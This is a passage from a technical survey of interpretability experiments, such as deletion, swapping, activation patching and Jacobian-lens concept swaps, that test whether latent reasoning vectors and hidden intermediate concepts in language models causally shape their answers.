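Removal can also make latent thoughts seem more important than they are. In *CALR*, Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined Render-of-Thought, a model that learns latent thoughts from images of written solutions. On 300 problems from GSM8k-Aug, deleting the model's thoughts cut its accuracy from 43% to 1%. When they were instead replaced with thoughts from a different problem, accuracy was 42% and 98% of the answers stayed the same. With one fixed sequence of thoughts for every problem, accuracy was 43%.

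The model needs something in those positions, but not the thoughts it computed for the specific problem. Its 1% is far below the 26% that the same base model reaches on the full test set when trained to answer immediately. As with Coconut, deletion seems to disrupt the model's ability to answer at all, rather than remove a useful calculation.

Wei and colleagues found the opposite failure in DLR, a model whose latent thoughts come from a fixed set of codes. They could recover intermediate reasoning from the codes, yet deleting the codes lowered accuracy only from 53% to 51%. When they kept the codes but hid the question from the answering stage, accuracy fell to 1%. DLR is thus close to a real example of FORK, because its reasoning is readable but has almost no effect on the answer. The researchers also proposed a training method meant to prevent both failures.

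LatentChem, the chemistry model that did equally well with another molecule's thoughts, resembles Render-of-Thought in that much of its loss without latent thoughts came from the changed layout of its responses. With the latent thoughts still removed, Lu and colleagues added a one-sentence instruction to include a descriptive paragraph in the answer. This raised the score from 0.0610 to 0.1157, recovering 57% of the loss.

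The positions still have to hold suitable vectors. LatentChem scored 0.0815 with zeros in all ten positions and 0.1564 when each position held its average vector over many molecules. Lu and colleagues also trained their own latent models that kept the same answer format without their latent thoughts. Removing the thoughts hardly changed those models' scores.

### A chess model and the effect of zeros

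*The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026) compares several ways of removing latent thoughts in one model. Kshirsagar trained Qwen3-14B to replace part of its written chess analysis with four latent thoughts, then used reinforcement learning to reward legal and strong moves. The table gives the results on 1,000 positions. An output is readable if it has the required structure and contains a move that software can parse.

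| Content of the four thought positions | Legal moves | Readable outputs |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own thoughts | 56.7% | 100% |
| One fixed vector, averaged over other boards | 56.5% | 100% |
| Random vectors of the usual size | 55.5% | 100% |
| Positions deleted | 54.7% | 100% |
| Padding tokens | 46.1% | 83.3% |
| Zeros | 11.3% | 19.0% |

If we used only zeros, we would conclude that the model depends heavily on its latent thoughts, but deletion alone would suggest that it hardly uses them. With zeros, four out of five answers were malformed, but about 59% of the readable ones contained a legal move, slightly more than in normal runs. The positions where the model still produced readable answers may have been easier than average. Even so, zeros seem to have damaged its ability to write an answer much more than its ability to play chess, which helps to explain why the two tests differ.

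The padding tokens were meant to restore the text's original length neutrally, but they did more harm than deleting the positions. The model had always ignored padding in training, so making it attend to padding was itself a disturbance.

Kshirsagar also ran the tests on 100 positions before and after reinforcement learning, and concluded that the training had made the model more robust. When zeros replaced the latent thoughts, the model kept 1 of its 48 legal moves before the training and 9 of its 58 afterwards. The share it kept rose, but it lost about the same number of legal moves, 47 before and 49 after.

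This is a limited test of reasoning. The model chose the chess engine's preferred move about 10% of the time, which Kshirsagar estimates is close to the rate for random legal moves. The model may therefore have done little useful calculation for the latent thoughts to represent. The results also come from a single training run.

Kshirsagar contrasts these results with those of Switch, a latent reasoning model for mathematics. Its developers tested only problems the model had solved using latent steps. Zeroing those steps made 67% of the answers wrong, skipping them made 19% wrong, and replacing them with random vectors of the usual size made 9.5% wrong. The developers took this as evidence that the latent steps contribute to the answers, while Kshirsagar reads a similar ordering in chess as evidence that the content of the steps doesn't matter.

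Both readings can be right, each about its own model. The Switch test includes only correct answers, so its three figures estimate Pearl's probability of necessity, each against a different alternative. The 9.5% figure is the most relevant to content, because replacing the thoughts with random vectors keeps the positions filled but destroys the thoughts' content. In the chess model, the corresponding change was too small to distinguish from chance.

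### How to test for content

The results for four of these models line up as follows, as a share of each model's normal score:

| Model and measure | Thoughts deleted or blocked | Thoughts from another input | One fixed replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Render-of-Thought, arithmetic accuracy | 2% | 98% | 100% |
| LatentChem, description score | 39% | 98% | 101% |
| DLR, arithmetic accuracy | 96% | about 100% | about 100% |
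| Chess model, legal moves | 96% | not tested | 100% |

If deleting the latent thoughts hurts performance but swapping them between inputs does not, the model needs latent thoughts to be present but does not need their specific content. This may be because the model ignores the differences between the thoughts, or because the thoughts hardly differ. In the chess model, thoughts from different boards had an average cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. In LatentChem, a pattern shared by all molecules accounted for 96% of the variation in the thoughts on the description task. Swapping thoughts between two inputs therefore changed the thoughts very little in both models.

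Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, made the same kind of swap on MMLU and compared it with swapping written reasoning. When they gave Llama 3 8B the written reasoning from another question, its accuracy fell from 62.8% to 43.4%. When they swapped the latent thoughts of a Coconut version of the model, accuracy went from 60.9% to 61.0%. Three other models lost 38 to 50 points with swapped written reasoning and at most 3.4 with swapped latent thoughts.

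The swap changed 17.9% of the Coconut version's answers, but accuracy stayed stable because about as many answers became right as became wrong. Across the four models, swapping latent thoughts changed 8% to 23% of answers, while swapping written reasoning changed 53% to 75%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that latent thoughts act as placeholders and provide at most a weak bias. The changed answers suggest that this bias is not always negligible.

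The comparison also favours written reasoning in two ways. First, text from another question may recommend an option, which the model can copy, and the accuracy of two models did fall to about the 25% expected from guessing. Second, the Coconut models had learned their latent thoughts on PrOntoQA, where Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that such models hardly need them. A test on general-knowledge questions gives little indication of what latent thoughts trained on arithmetic would do.

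For Coconut and CODI in arithmetic, the large losses after deletion don't show whether the models need the content of the thoughts or only the format. Replacing a thought with an average vector is more informative, because the position still holds a typical vector and loses only what is specific to the problem. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* tested this on CODI with Llama, along with zeros and several kinds of noise. The same thoughts tended to matter most under every replacement, although weaker disturbances changed fewer answers. In the model from the team problem, vectors averaged over problems with the same intermediate value left accuracy unchanged, but vectors from problems with different values lowered it at the two positions that decode to 8 and 16.

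## Replacing an intermediate value: tests of sufficiency

If a model adds 8 and 16 to get 24, changing the 16 to a 20 should change its answer to 28. As with the invented programs, an answer that matches the prediction is better evidence than one that only changes.

### Clean, corrupted and patched runs

Researchers usually make such replacements by activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the procedure. On the team problem, it takes three runs:

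1. In the clean run, the model answers the original question, with 3 members, 5 recruits and 2 additional people each. The intermediate values are 8 and 16, and the answer is 24.
2. In the corrupted run, it answers the same question with other numbers, such as 4, 6 and 3. The intermediate values are 10 and 30, and the answer is 40.
3. In the patched run, the model answers one of the two questions again, but the researcher overwrites one hidden state with the state saved from the other run. The model computes everything after that point from the new state.

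The second question determines what the experiment tests. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Patching in states from "The Louvre is in" shows where the model handles the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence shows where it stores the language. Similarly, patching between two team problems that differ only in their numbers isolates the effect of the numbers. A patch from an unrelated question would also change the topic and the order of the operations.

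A researcher can patch in either direction. Copying a clean state into the corrupted run tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the clean answer when everything else stays corrupted. Copying a corrupted state into the clean run tests whether the clean state is necessary for the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first "denoising" and the second "noising", and stress that one is not simply the reverse of the other.

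Necessity and sufficiency differ when a step needs two values. If the last step adds 8 and 16, corrupting either value stops the model from answering 24. But if the corrupted run has 10 in place of 8, restoring only the 16 should make the model answer 26. A researcher who only counts how often the answer returns to 24 would conclude that the 16 had no effect, even though the model used it as expected.

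Redundancy has the opposite effect. When two thoughts each hold a copy of the 8, damaging one may not change the answer, but restoring one can bring the answer back. Backups in real models are often incomplete. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, later components in the hydra-effect study compensated for about 70% of the lost contribution, leaving a smaller but still visible effect.

Restoring a state from late in the clean run can also mislead, because that state already reflects everything the model computed before it. The hidden state just before the answer may already contain 24. Copying it into the corrupted run would then bring back 24 even if the model had never used an 8 or a 16. It is therefore easy to find a sufficient state but hard to show what makes it sufficient.

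### Three grades of evidence

The possible outcomes of a patch differ in how much they show:

| Outcome | What it supports | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The answer changes | The answer depends on the patched state in some way | General damage |
| The answer changes more often than after a random patch of similar size | The state carries information that matters for the answer | The patch changed something other than the decoded value |
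| The answer becomes the number that the hypothesis predicts | The model uses the value in the proposed calculation | The patch carried over a final answer that happens to be the same number |

Choosing the source problem carefully can rule out the last alternative. Suppose the 20 comes from a problem in which a team of 4 recruits 6 people, and each member then recruits 2 more. The answer to that problem is 10 + 20 = 30. If the patch carries only the 20, the model should combine it with its own 8 and output 28. If the patch carries the other problem's final answer, the model should output 30. The researcher also has to count how often random patches produce 28, since some will do so by chance.

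*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends combining several interventions. Evidence for a mechanism would be strong if patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples. A single patch can fail for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis. The restored value may not fit its corrupted surroundings, or the information may be spread over more than one vector.

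### Changing the 16 in the team problem

The study that decoded the team problem from CODI also ran several patching experiments on the model. The first, already mentioned, replaced one latent vector at a time with an average over other problems. Averages over problems with the same intermediate values left accuracy unchanged, while averages over problems with different values lowered it at the third and fifth positions. At the last two positions, even random vectors did not lower accuracy.

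A team of 2 that recruits 6 has 8 members, as does a team of 3 that recruits 5. The first of these results shows that the third vector from the team-of-2 problem can replace the one from the team-of-3 problem, so the model doesn't need anything besides this total that the replaced vector may contain about the original problem.

The loss of accuracy is weaker evidence, because the patch may work more like an ablation than a replacement. If the problems behind an average also differ from one another, the averaged vector may not clearly represent any number.

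The researchers therefore tried to insert specific values. They averaged the fifth vectors of problems that shared a second intermediate value, patched the average into a problem where that value was different, and checked whether the model gave the answer that follows from the inserted value. In the team problem, replacing the 16 with a 20 should produce 28. They tried averages from the same template and from other templates, and a version that also overwrote the hidden states at that position in every layer.

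Without a patch, the model almost never gave the predicted number. It gave that number significantly more often with any of the three patches, and much more often with them than with a random vector. This is evidence of the third grade, and it is hard to explain unless the fifth vector carries a number that the model uses. The averages from other templates are particularly informative because those problems have different stories and share little with the team problem except the value.

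However, most answers did not follow the patch. The researchers describe the rate of change as "not very high" and point out that they altered only one vector while the question still pointed to the original answer. The model can compute 16 again from the 3, the 5 and the 2, so after the patch it has two conflicting values. The researchers had seen signs of this second route in the hidden states at the question itself, which contained traces of the intermediate results and the final answer before any latent reasoning had taken place.

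Among the invented programs, this model resembles CHAIN on some problems and FORK on others. BACKUP is a poorer match, since BACKUP always uses a number in its slot when there is one. The model may also combine both routes on every problem, with the question usually outweighing the patched vector. The rate of predicted answers alone can't distinguish these possibilities. It would help to measure how the probabilities of 24 and 28 change within each problem, because a mixture of routes should raise the probability of 28 even where the model still answers 24.

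### Taking the numbers out of the question

The same researchers removed the numbers from the question to test whether the thoughts were sufficient without them. They did this by running 50 versions of each template with different numbers and averaging the hidden states at the question. The averages preserved the structure of the task but blurred the specific numbers, and the model almost never answered correctly.

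They then put latent thoughts back in. With the thoughts from the original problem, accuracy recovered to about 20%, compared with 55% in normal use. Thoughts averaged over other problems with the same intermediate values did about as well, but thoughts with different values did not restore any accuracy.

The match between the first two conditions suggests that the thoughts contribute mostly intermediate values here, since the averages preserved little else about the problem. The 20% accuracy is much easier to interpret than a drop after deletion, because a model that no longer has the numbers in the question is very unlikely to answer that many problems correctly by chance.

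Still, the thoughts restored only a little over a third of the model's usual accuracy. Part of the shortfall may come from the averaged question, which is unlike anything in the training data and may disrupt the model's later steps. The model may also need the question's numbers as well as the thoughts. CODI learned from solutions that omit the final equation, so it must do the last step after the latent reasoning. In the team problem that step is 8 + 16, and the thoughts contain both numbers, but if the last step used a number from the question, correct thoughts alone could not be enough.

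The condition with different values could have been another test. If the thoughts came from a problem about a team with 10 members and 20 newcomers, a model that relied on them should answer 30. Counting only correct answers treats that 30 as a failure, although it would be the clearest sign that the thoughts had determined the result.

### Interventions in *Scratchpad Thinking*

*Scratchpad Thinking*, by Goyal and colleagues, also went beyond decoding to test its proposed cycle of storage at even-numbered steps and calculation at odd-numbered ones. The researchers looked for numerical features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a hidden state into many components, only a few of which are active at once. Interfering with these features disrupted performance most at the storage steps. When they forced CODI to answer early, accuracy jumped after the calculation steps.

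Both findings fit the cycle, and the first also fits the patching results on the team problem. The third and fifth vectors are numbers 2 and 4 when counted from zero, which is where the cycle would place stored results. Besides suggesting where the model keeps a stored number, the jumps in accuracy suggest when the model uses it, which patches at a single position cannot do.

But a larger disruption at the storage steps is evidence of the second grade at most. Such an intervention can do more damage at steps with more numerical information, whether or not the model uses that information as a scratchpad. To show that an odd-numbered step multiplies a stored 8 by 2, one would change the 8 to a 9 and look for an 18 at the later step. Similarly, the early answers show that the model needed more processing, but not which number it was processing.

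### How much all the thoughts restore together

A single vector may have little effect because the others still contain the old values. Aswal and colleagues addressed this by restoring all the latent thoughts at once, in the test already mentioned for the graph task. For the corrupted run they used a different question from the same dataset, with a different answer. They then copied the clean hidden states at a chosen set of positions, one layer at a time, and measured how close the model's probabilities for the answer tokens came to those of the clean run:

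IE = 1 − KL(clean ‖ patched) / KL(clean ‖ corrupted)

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the tokens of the answer. The indirect effect (IE) is 1 if the patch fully restores the clean probabilities, 0 if it restores nothing, and negative if it moves the probabilities further from the clean ones.

The next table applies the formula to the average divergences in arithmetic, using the layer at which each patch worked best:

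| Model | GPT-2, all thoughts | GPT-2, whole question | Llama, all thoughts | Llama, whole question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 69% | 52% | 20% | 49% |
| CODI | 48% | 60% | 29% | 55% |
| Pause tokens | 43% | 54% | 47% | 64% |
| Perturbed curriculum | 64% | 50% | 14% | 31% |

On GPT-2, replacing the thoughts can move the answer well away from the one for the question that the model is reading. In Coconut, the thoughts affect the answer more than the question's hidden states do. Aswal and colleagues describe the thoughts as the best place to patch in CODI as well, but in these averages the question has the larger effect. On Llama, the question has more influence than the thoughts in every model. The pause-token model again shows that the loop isn't needed, because patching its thought positions restores a good part of the answer without it.

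On the graph task, restoring the whole question recovered 88% to 93% in the GPT-2 models. Restoring all the thoughts recovered 7% in Coconut and 2% in the perturbed-curriculum model. But Aswal and colleagues found small effects when they patched the outputs of the attention layers separately, so the influence may not be exactly zero.

The indirect effect of 69% is the proportional fall in average divergence from the clean run, not the share of answers that the patch restored. If the clean run gives each token a probability close to 1, its divergence from another run is roughly the negative logarithm of the probability that the other run gives to that token. Coconut's average divergence fell from 10.16 to 3.17, which corresponds to a rise in typical probability from about one in 26,000 to about 4%. At 4%, another answer would often still be more probable. The average may also combine some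 problems that the patch restored completely with others that it hardly changed.

The latent thoughts of the perturbed-curriculum model on GPT-2 recovered 64% of the clean behaviour, but the model became more accurate when Aswal and colleagues removed them. Latent thoughts can therefore influence which answer a model gives even when it would be more accurate without them.

We also can't tell from these patches which information in the thoughts causes the effect. Movement towards the clean answer is more specific than general disruption, but patching in the thoughts from a different question transfers everything they contain, which may include the 8 and the 16, or the 24. The problem with late states appears on Llama, where restoring only the marker between the thoughts and the answer recovered 73% in Coconut, far more than restoring all the thoughts together. The model may already have computed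 the answer by that point.

### Swapping thoughts between twin questions

*What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos, 2026) uses a version of the swap that controls for most of these differences. It changes one number in a question to create a twin, and inserts the twin's latent thought into the original. For instance, if the 5 in the team problem becomes a 6, the twin's steps are 9, 18 and 27. A model that relies entirely on its thoughts should answer 27, although the question it reads still leads to 24.

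With written reasoning, the answer matched the twin's in 97% of cases. CODI's answer matched in 32% and Coconut's in 7%. PCCoT, which refines several latent thoughts in parallel, reached 28%. Ouali and colleagues' own model, which gradually turns random noise into a latent thought, reached 40% after its first stage of training and 37% after its second.

The two questions are nearly identical, so the swap introduces no new topic or plan, and an answer counts as a match only if it is the exact number predicted. CODI's 32% is therefore good evidence that its thoughts sometimes determine the answer. But like patching all the thoughts, this test doesn't show whether the twin's thought contains 9 and 18 or contains 27.

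The comparison with written reasoning probably exaggerates the difference. Written solutions often end with the final equation, so a model can get the twin's answer by copying the last number in the text. CODI has to combine the inserted values itself and may take some of the numbers it needs from the original question.

A model can also fail to match the twin's answer even when it uses the inserted thoughts. When the tenth in the problem about Ali's medals became a twentieth, the answer doubled from 390 to 780, but CODI's decoded 17 and 39 stayed the same. If a researcher inserted the twin's thoughts into the original problem, a model that used them perfectly would still answer 390, and the test would count this as a failure because it expects 780. Researchers could avoid this problem by scoring each swap against the answer that follows from the inserted values and the original question.

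### Do early latent vectors encode and steer the reasoning?

In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) make the strongest positive claim, that latent vectors are faithful, compressed encodings of reasoning steps and that the early ones are "causal hubs" with a particularly strong effect on the answer. They used Coconut and CODI versions of models with three to eight billion parameters, much larger than those in most of the studies above.

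To support their claim of faithful encoding, they compared latent thoughts with written reasoning. They trained a linear map from averaged latent thoughts to the hidden state at the end of the corresponding written step. Applying the map raised the thoughts' cosine similarity to that state by 0.61. The logit lens gave the right top token 38% of the time.

This shows that the thoughts and the written steps share recoverable information, but that information could come from the question behind both. The map could also raise the similarity by learning the direction that all written steps share across problems. A comparison with the average written state, or with a map trained on the question's hidden states, would show how much the latent thoughts add. "Faithful" here means recoverable, a weaker property than causing the answer.

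Chang and colleagues then intervened on the vectors:

| Intervention | Answers changed | Change in log-probability of the target answer |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all latent thoughts | 10.7% | −0.15 |
| Keep only the first thought | 8.7% | −0.12 |
| Turn an early thought towards one from a similar problem | 21.5% | +0.85 |
| Move an early thought along the gradient | 24.1% | +1.02 |
| Insert another problem's latent thoughts | 2.5% | −0.05 |
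| Insert another problem's written reasoning | 95.0% | −4.51 |

The removal results don't show that the models depend heavily on early thoughts. Almost 90% of the answers stayed the same without any latent thoughts, and keeping the first one raised that share by only 2 points. Aswal and colleagues' patching results on GPT-2 are somewhat better evidence of such dependence. In Coconut, restoring any one of the first three thoughts recovered about 40% of the clean behaviour, while restoring the last recovered 7%. In CODI, restoring any one of the first five recovered a little over 20%, so only the last stood out. An early thought can also influence the answer through more later steps, whatever it contains.

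The two targeted edits had larger effects than removing everything. The gradient edit changes the second thought *z* as follows:

*z*′ = *z* − η ‖*z*‖ ∇*L* / ‖∇*L*‖

Here *L* is the loss on the correct answer and η sets the size of the step. The loss rises fastest along the gradient, so a small enough step in the opposite direction makes the correct answer more probable whenever the vector affects it at all. The edit therefore rules out FORK, in which the gradient would be zero. It does not show that the vector contained an intermediate value or that the edit corrected one, because the same procedure would work on a vector that decodes to nonsense.

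The other edit, spherical interpolation, turns the second thought slightly towards a target vector without changing its length. The target is the last latent thought of the most similar training problem. That problem will usually have different numbers, so if the model used the edited vector as an intermediate value, the edit should push the model towards a wrong value. But the target answer became about 2.3 times as likely. The edit may have strengthened something that similar problems share, such as the type of calculation. If so, the effect has little to do with the decoded number.

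Neither edit was compared with a random change of the same size. General damage is an unlikely explanation because the target answer became more probable, but this control would still show how easily these models change their answers when an early thought is disturbed.

Chang and colleagues inserted latent thoughts from another problem and took the result as evidence that latent thoughts transfer a reasoning plan. They report that the effect was towards the other problem's answer 48.3% of the time, compared with 30.0% for written reasoning. But the inserted thoughts changed only 2.5% of the answers. If the effect could only be towards or away from the other problem's answer, 48.3% is also about what chance would produce.

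The edits improved accuracy slightly on every benchmark. On GSM8k, for example, the gradient edit raised the accuracy of the Coconut version of Qwen3-8B from 50.4% to 52.2%, and interpolation raised it to 51.6%. The accuracies from tuning the edits are identical to these test results, so the researchers may have chosen the settings for this model on the test problems. They kept the same settings for the other models and benchmarks, where the gains were of similar size. If the gradient edit used the correct answer in these tests too, its gains are weak evidence of what the model could do unaided.

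These results support the claim that early vectors can steer the answer. To show that the decoded content causes the answer, an edit would have to change, say, a decoded 8 to a 9, change as little else in the vector as possible, and produce the answer that follows from 9. The patch on the fifth vector in the team problem comes closer to this than any of Chang and colleagues' edits, but it worked on only some of the problems and in a much smaller model.

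## Hidden steps in ordinary language models: two-hop questions and the Jacobian lens

An ordinary language model has no positions set aside for latent thoughts, so researchers first have to find where it holds an unstated intermediate result. They usually look for it with two-hop questions, such as "What is the currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands?" These questions suit intervention experiments because researchers know the middle term in advance (here, France) and can predict the specific new answer that the model should give if they replace it with another country.

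In 2024, Yang and colleagues used prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the middle term is Stevie Wonder. They found substantial evidence that models recall the middle term, but only moderate evidence that models then use it for the second step. Later that year, Biran and colleagues found that models often identify the middle term in early layers but begin the second step late, when few layers remain. They copied hidden states from later layers back into earlier ones, which gives the model more layers to complete the second step. For up to 66% of the questions a model had got wrong, at least one such copy produced the right answer. This measure is generous because they could try many copies for each question.

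In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found internal features for Texas on the path from "Dallas" to the answer, "Austin". When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a more direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seemed to use the intermediate step through Texas and a shortcut at the same time.

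### How the Jacobian lens works

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a readout that makes such experiments much cheaper. It measures how the model's final-layer states would change if a hidden state changed slightly. The result is a matrix of slopes called a Jacobian, with one entry for each pair of a number in the hidden state and a number in a final-layer state. For each layer ℓ, the researchers average these matrices over a thousand passages of text, over every position *t*, and over every position *t*′ from *t* onwards:

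*J*(ℓ) = E[ ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*) ]

To decode a hidden state *h*, the Jacobian lens multiplies it by this matrix and then applies the model's own normalisation and output layer:

JacobianLens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J*(ℓ) *h*))

The words at the top of the resulting list are the ones that such a state tends to make the model write, immediately or later. The logit lens is the special case in which *J*(ℓ) leaves *h* unchanged, so it does not correct for differences in format between layers. The Jacobian lens also counts effects on later words, which helps because a model can represent a concept long before writing it, or without ever writing it.

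On a question about the colour of the fourth planet from the sun, the Jacobian lens returned "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successively higher layers. The logit lens also returned "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but lower down it returned fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens, which tends to return the model's upcoming output, gave "red" at almost every layer. Across six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts, the Jacobian lens found more of those concepts than either of the other lenses, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-hop questions. The Jacobian lens returns mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers and mostly the next word in the last few.

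### What an average effect leaves open

Unlike a probe, the Jacobian lens is built from causal effects, but it averages them over other texts. Suppose a direction in the hidden state raises the score of "spider" by 10 in one text out of ten and has no effect in the other nine. Its average effect is 1, and the lens applies this average to every text, including the nine where the direction has no effect. Finding "spider" in a readout therefore does not show that the model is using it in the text at hand. The average also concerns how likely the model is to write "spider", but if the question is how many legs the animal has, a researcher needs to know whether "spider" makes the model write "8".

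Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, show how close such an average can come to an ordinary correlation. They treat the average of the present and later final-layer states as a function *y* = *f*(*h*) of the hidden state. If the hidden states follow a Gaussian distribution, a result called Stein's lemma gives:

E[∂*f*/∂*h*] = Cov(*y*, *h*) · Cov(*h*)⁻¹

The right-hand side is the slope of a linear regression, which researchers could estimate by recording ordinary runs without intervening. Real hidden states are not exactly Gaussian, and Yan and colleagues find that the resulting error is larger in layers further from the output.

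The derivation also assumes that the final states depend on a single hidden state. In a transformer, they depend on other positions too, which carry information about the same prompt. A regression would attribute part of the prompt's influence to *h*, whereas a Jacobian holds the other positions at that layer fixed. The Jacobian lens therefore avoids some of the confounding that affects probes, but it still cannot show what happens in a particular case.

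A minority of position pairs dominates the average. When Yan and colleagues built the lens for Qwen3-8B from only the strongest 20% of pairs, the correct intermediate concept appeared in about 22 readouts per prompt instead of 19.

### Turning a spider into an ant

Gurnee and colleagues needed an intervention to find out whether the model uses a decoded concept. One of their prompts is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answers 8, and in the middle layers the lens returns "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

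The lens assigns each word in the vocabulary a direction in the hidden state. To replace the spider with an ant, the researchers put the directions for "spider" and "ant" side by side in a matrix *V* and exchange how much of each the hidden state contains:

*c* = *V*⁺*h*

*h*′ = *h* + *V*(σ(*c*) − *c*)

Here *V*⁺ is the pseudoinverse of *V*, *c* holds the two amounts, and σ exchanges them. If the state contains 5 units of spider and 1 of ant, the swap leaves it with 1 of spider and 5 of ant. The part of the state at right angles to both directions does not change. Making this edit at every token position across a band of layers changes the model's first choice from 8 to 6, the number of legs on an ant.

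The edit is much more specific than patching a whole hidden state, because it leaves nearly all the other information about the question in place. The researchers repeated the test on 50 two-hop questions, replacing the true middle term with a random one from the same category. A swap counted as a success only if the answer implied by the replacement became the model's top-ranked output. Swaps succeeded on 54% of questions in Claude Haiku 4.5 and on 70% in the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along the directions of the logit lens or the tuned lens succeeded substantially less often.

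This is the third grade of evidence, in large models and on most of the questions. The failures are harder to interpret, because the model may have used a shortcut like the one from Dallas to Austin, or the lens direction may have matched the concept poorly. Poor matches are especially likely for names that span several tokens, since the lens has directions only for single tokens. For a question about the composer of *Swan Lake*, the researchers could not change the answer with the direction for "tch", the first fragment of Tchaikovsky. When they estimated directions for whole words from passages that lead up to each word, swapping the Tchaikovsky direction for the Beethoven one changed the answer from "Russian" to "German".

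### Does the swap insert the answer?

The direction for "spider" might overlap with the one for "8", and the direction for "ant" with the one for "6". Swapping the animals would then insert part of the answer directly, so the model would not have to look up how many legs an ant has.

To check this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which each swap took effect. If the ant direction worked only because it partly encoded the answer, 6, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. But among the successful trials in Sonnet 4.5, swapping the middle term took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. We would expect this gap if the model identifies the animal first and looks up its number of legs in later layers.

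Another experiment swapped the France direction for the China direction in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and each answer changed to the one for China. A direction that encoded only one answer could not have changed all three.

Across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the predicted answer ranked first in 76, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. At normal strength, success varied greatly with the type of concept, from 42 of 48 trials for countries to none of 48 for number words. Failures were most common when the original concept was only weakly present in the hidden state.

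The number result matters for experiments on arithmetic. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may compute with small integers outside the part of the state that the lens can decode, or that the directions for number words may not match how the model stores numbers. If the second explanation is right, a failed number swap is weak evidence about whether the model uses the number.

The lens did find numbers in a longer calculation. Given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Opus 4.5 answered 49. At the last position, 21 reached the top of the readout first, followed by 42 about eight percentage points of depth later and 49 only in the final layers. In patching experiments, the values affected the calculation at the same depths. A lens can therefore decode the right number in the right place even if its directions for number words are unreliable for changing that number.

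### Readable and unreadable parts of a concept

Lens directions make up only a small part of a hidden state. The best combination of the directions active at one time never explained more than 10% of the variation in the states beyond what random directions explain. The model might therefore store the copy of "spider" that it uses to answer somewhere the lens can't decode.

To test this, Gurnee and colleagues built a representation of each middle term without the lens. For China, they averaged hidden states over prompts that imply China through different clues and ask different things about it, then subtracted the average over all middle terms. They split this vector, which they call a probe, into two parts. The readable part is the best approximation they could make by adding up 25 lens directions with positive weights. It accounts for only about 10% to 15% of the probe's variance, and the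 unreadable part is the rest. They then ran the swap on 90 two-hop questions:

| What the researchers swapped | Predicted answer came first |
|---|---|
| Lens directions alone | 60% |
| Readable part of the probe | 61% |
| Unreadable part of the probe | 28% |
| Unreadable part, with the readable part held fixed | 6% |

The readable part had more than twice the effect of the unreadable part, despite being much smaller. The unreadable part's 28% success rate could also be indirect, if later layers use that part to write the new concept into the readable part. When Gurnee and colleagues prevented this by holding the readable part at its values from the ordinary run, the success rate fell to 6%.

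They conclude that the readable part carries most of the effect on the answer. However, holding that part fixed also preserves the original concept. When they replace China with France in the unreadable part, the readable part still represents China. The CODI test had a similar conflict between an inserted 20 and a question that still implied 16. The 6% shows that the unreadable part rarely determines the answer when the two parts conflict, but the model may still use it when they agree.

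### "Spanish" decodes in four tasks but matters in two

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the same decoded value can matter in one task and not in another. They gave Sonnet 4.5 short passages in a recognisable language without naming the language, and set four kinds of task:

- In explicit report, the model names the language.
- In flexible inference, the model uses the language to answer something else, such as a question about a famous author who wrote in it.
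- In continuation, the model carries on with the passage.
- In anomaly detection, the model says whether the passage switches to another language partway through.

For a Spanish passage, they swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French" at the tokens of the question:

| Task | Usual answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in the language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
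| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Detect a French sentence in the passage | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the Jacobian lens decoded the name of the language at similar rates in all four tasks. The swap changed the answer on essentially every trial of the explicit report and flexible inference tasks, but left continuation and anomaly detection largely unchanged.

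The same swap worked in the other two tasks, so a weak intervention can't explain the difference. The model behaved like CHAIN when it had to name an author and like FORK when it had to continue the text. Finding "Spanish" in the readout would not have let a monitor distinguish these two cases.

The model uses the fact that a passage is Spanish when it continues in Spanish. The result shows only that it does not rely on the copy of this fact that the researchers swapped. They left the passage's tokens unchanged, so the model could still get the language from them. It could also have used the tokens for the author question, but it followed the swapped value instead.

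Information can also affect the output without appearing in the readout. Sonnet 4.5 can continue a passage with line breaks at about the right column, so it must keep track of line length. In eleven such passages, almost no numbers appeared in the readout while the model continued the text, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed one answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the count, the swap changed the answer from F to S.

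Gurnee and colleagues call tasks like continuation "automatic" and suggest the readable part matters mainly when a model has to pass a value to an operation that the prompt specifies. They admit they cannot yet predict which tasks depend on it.

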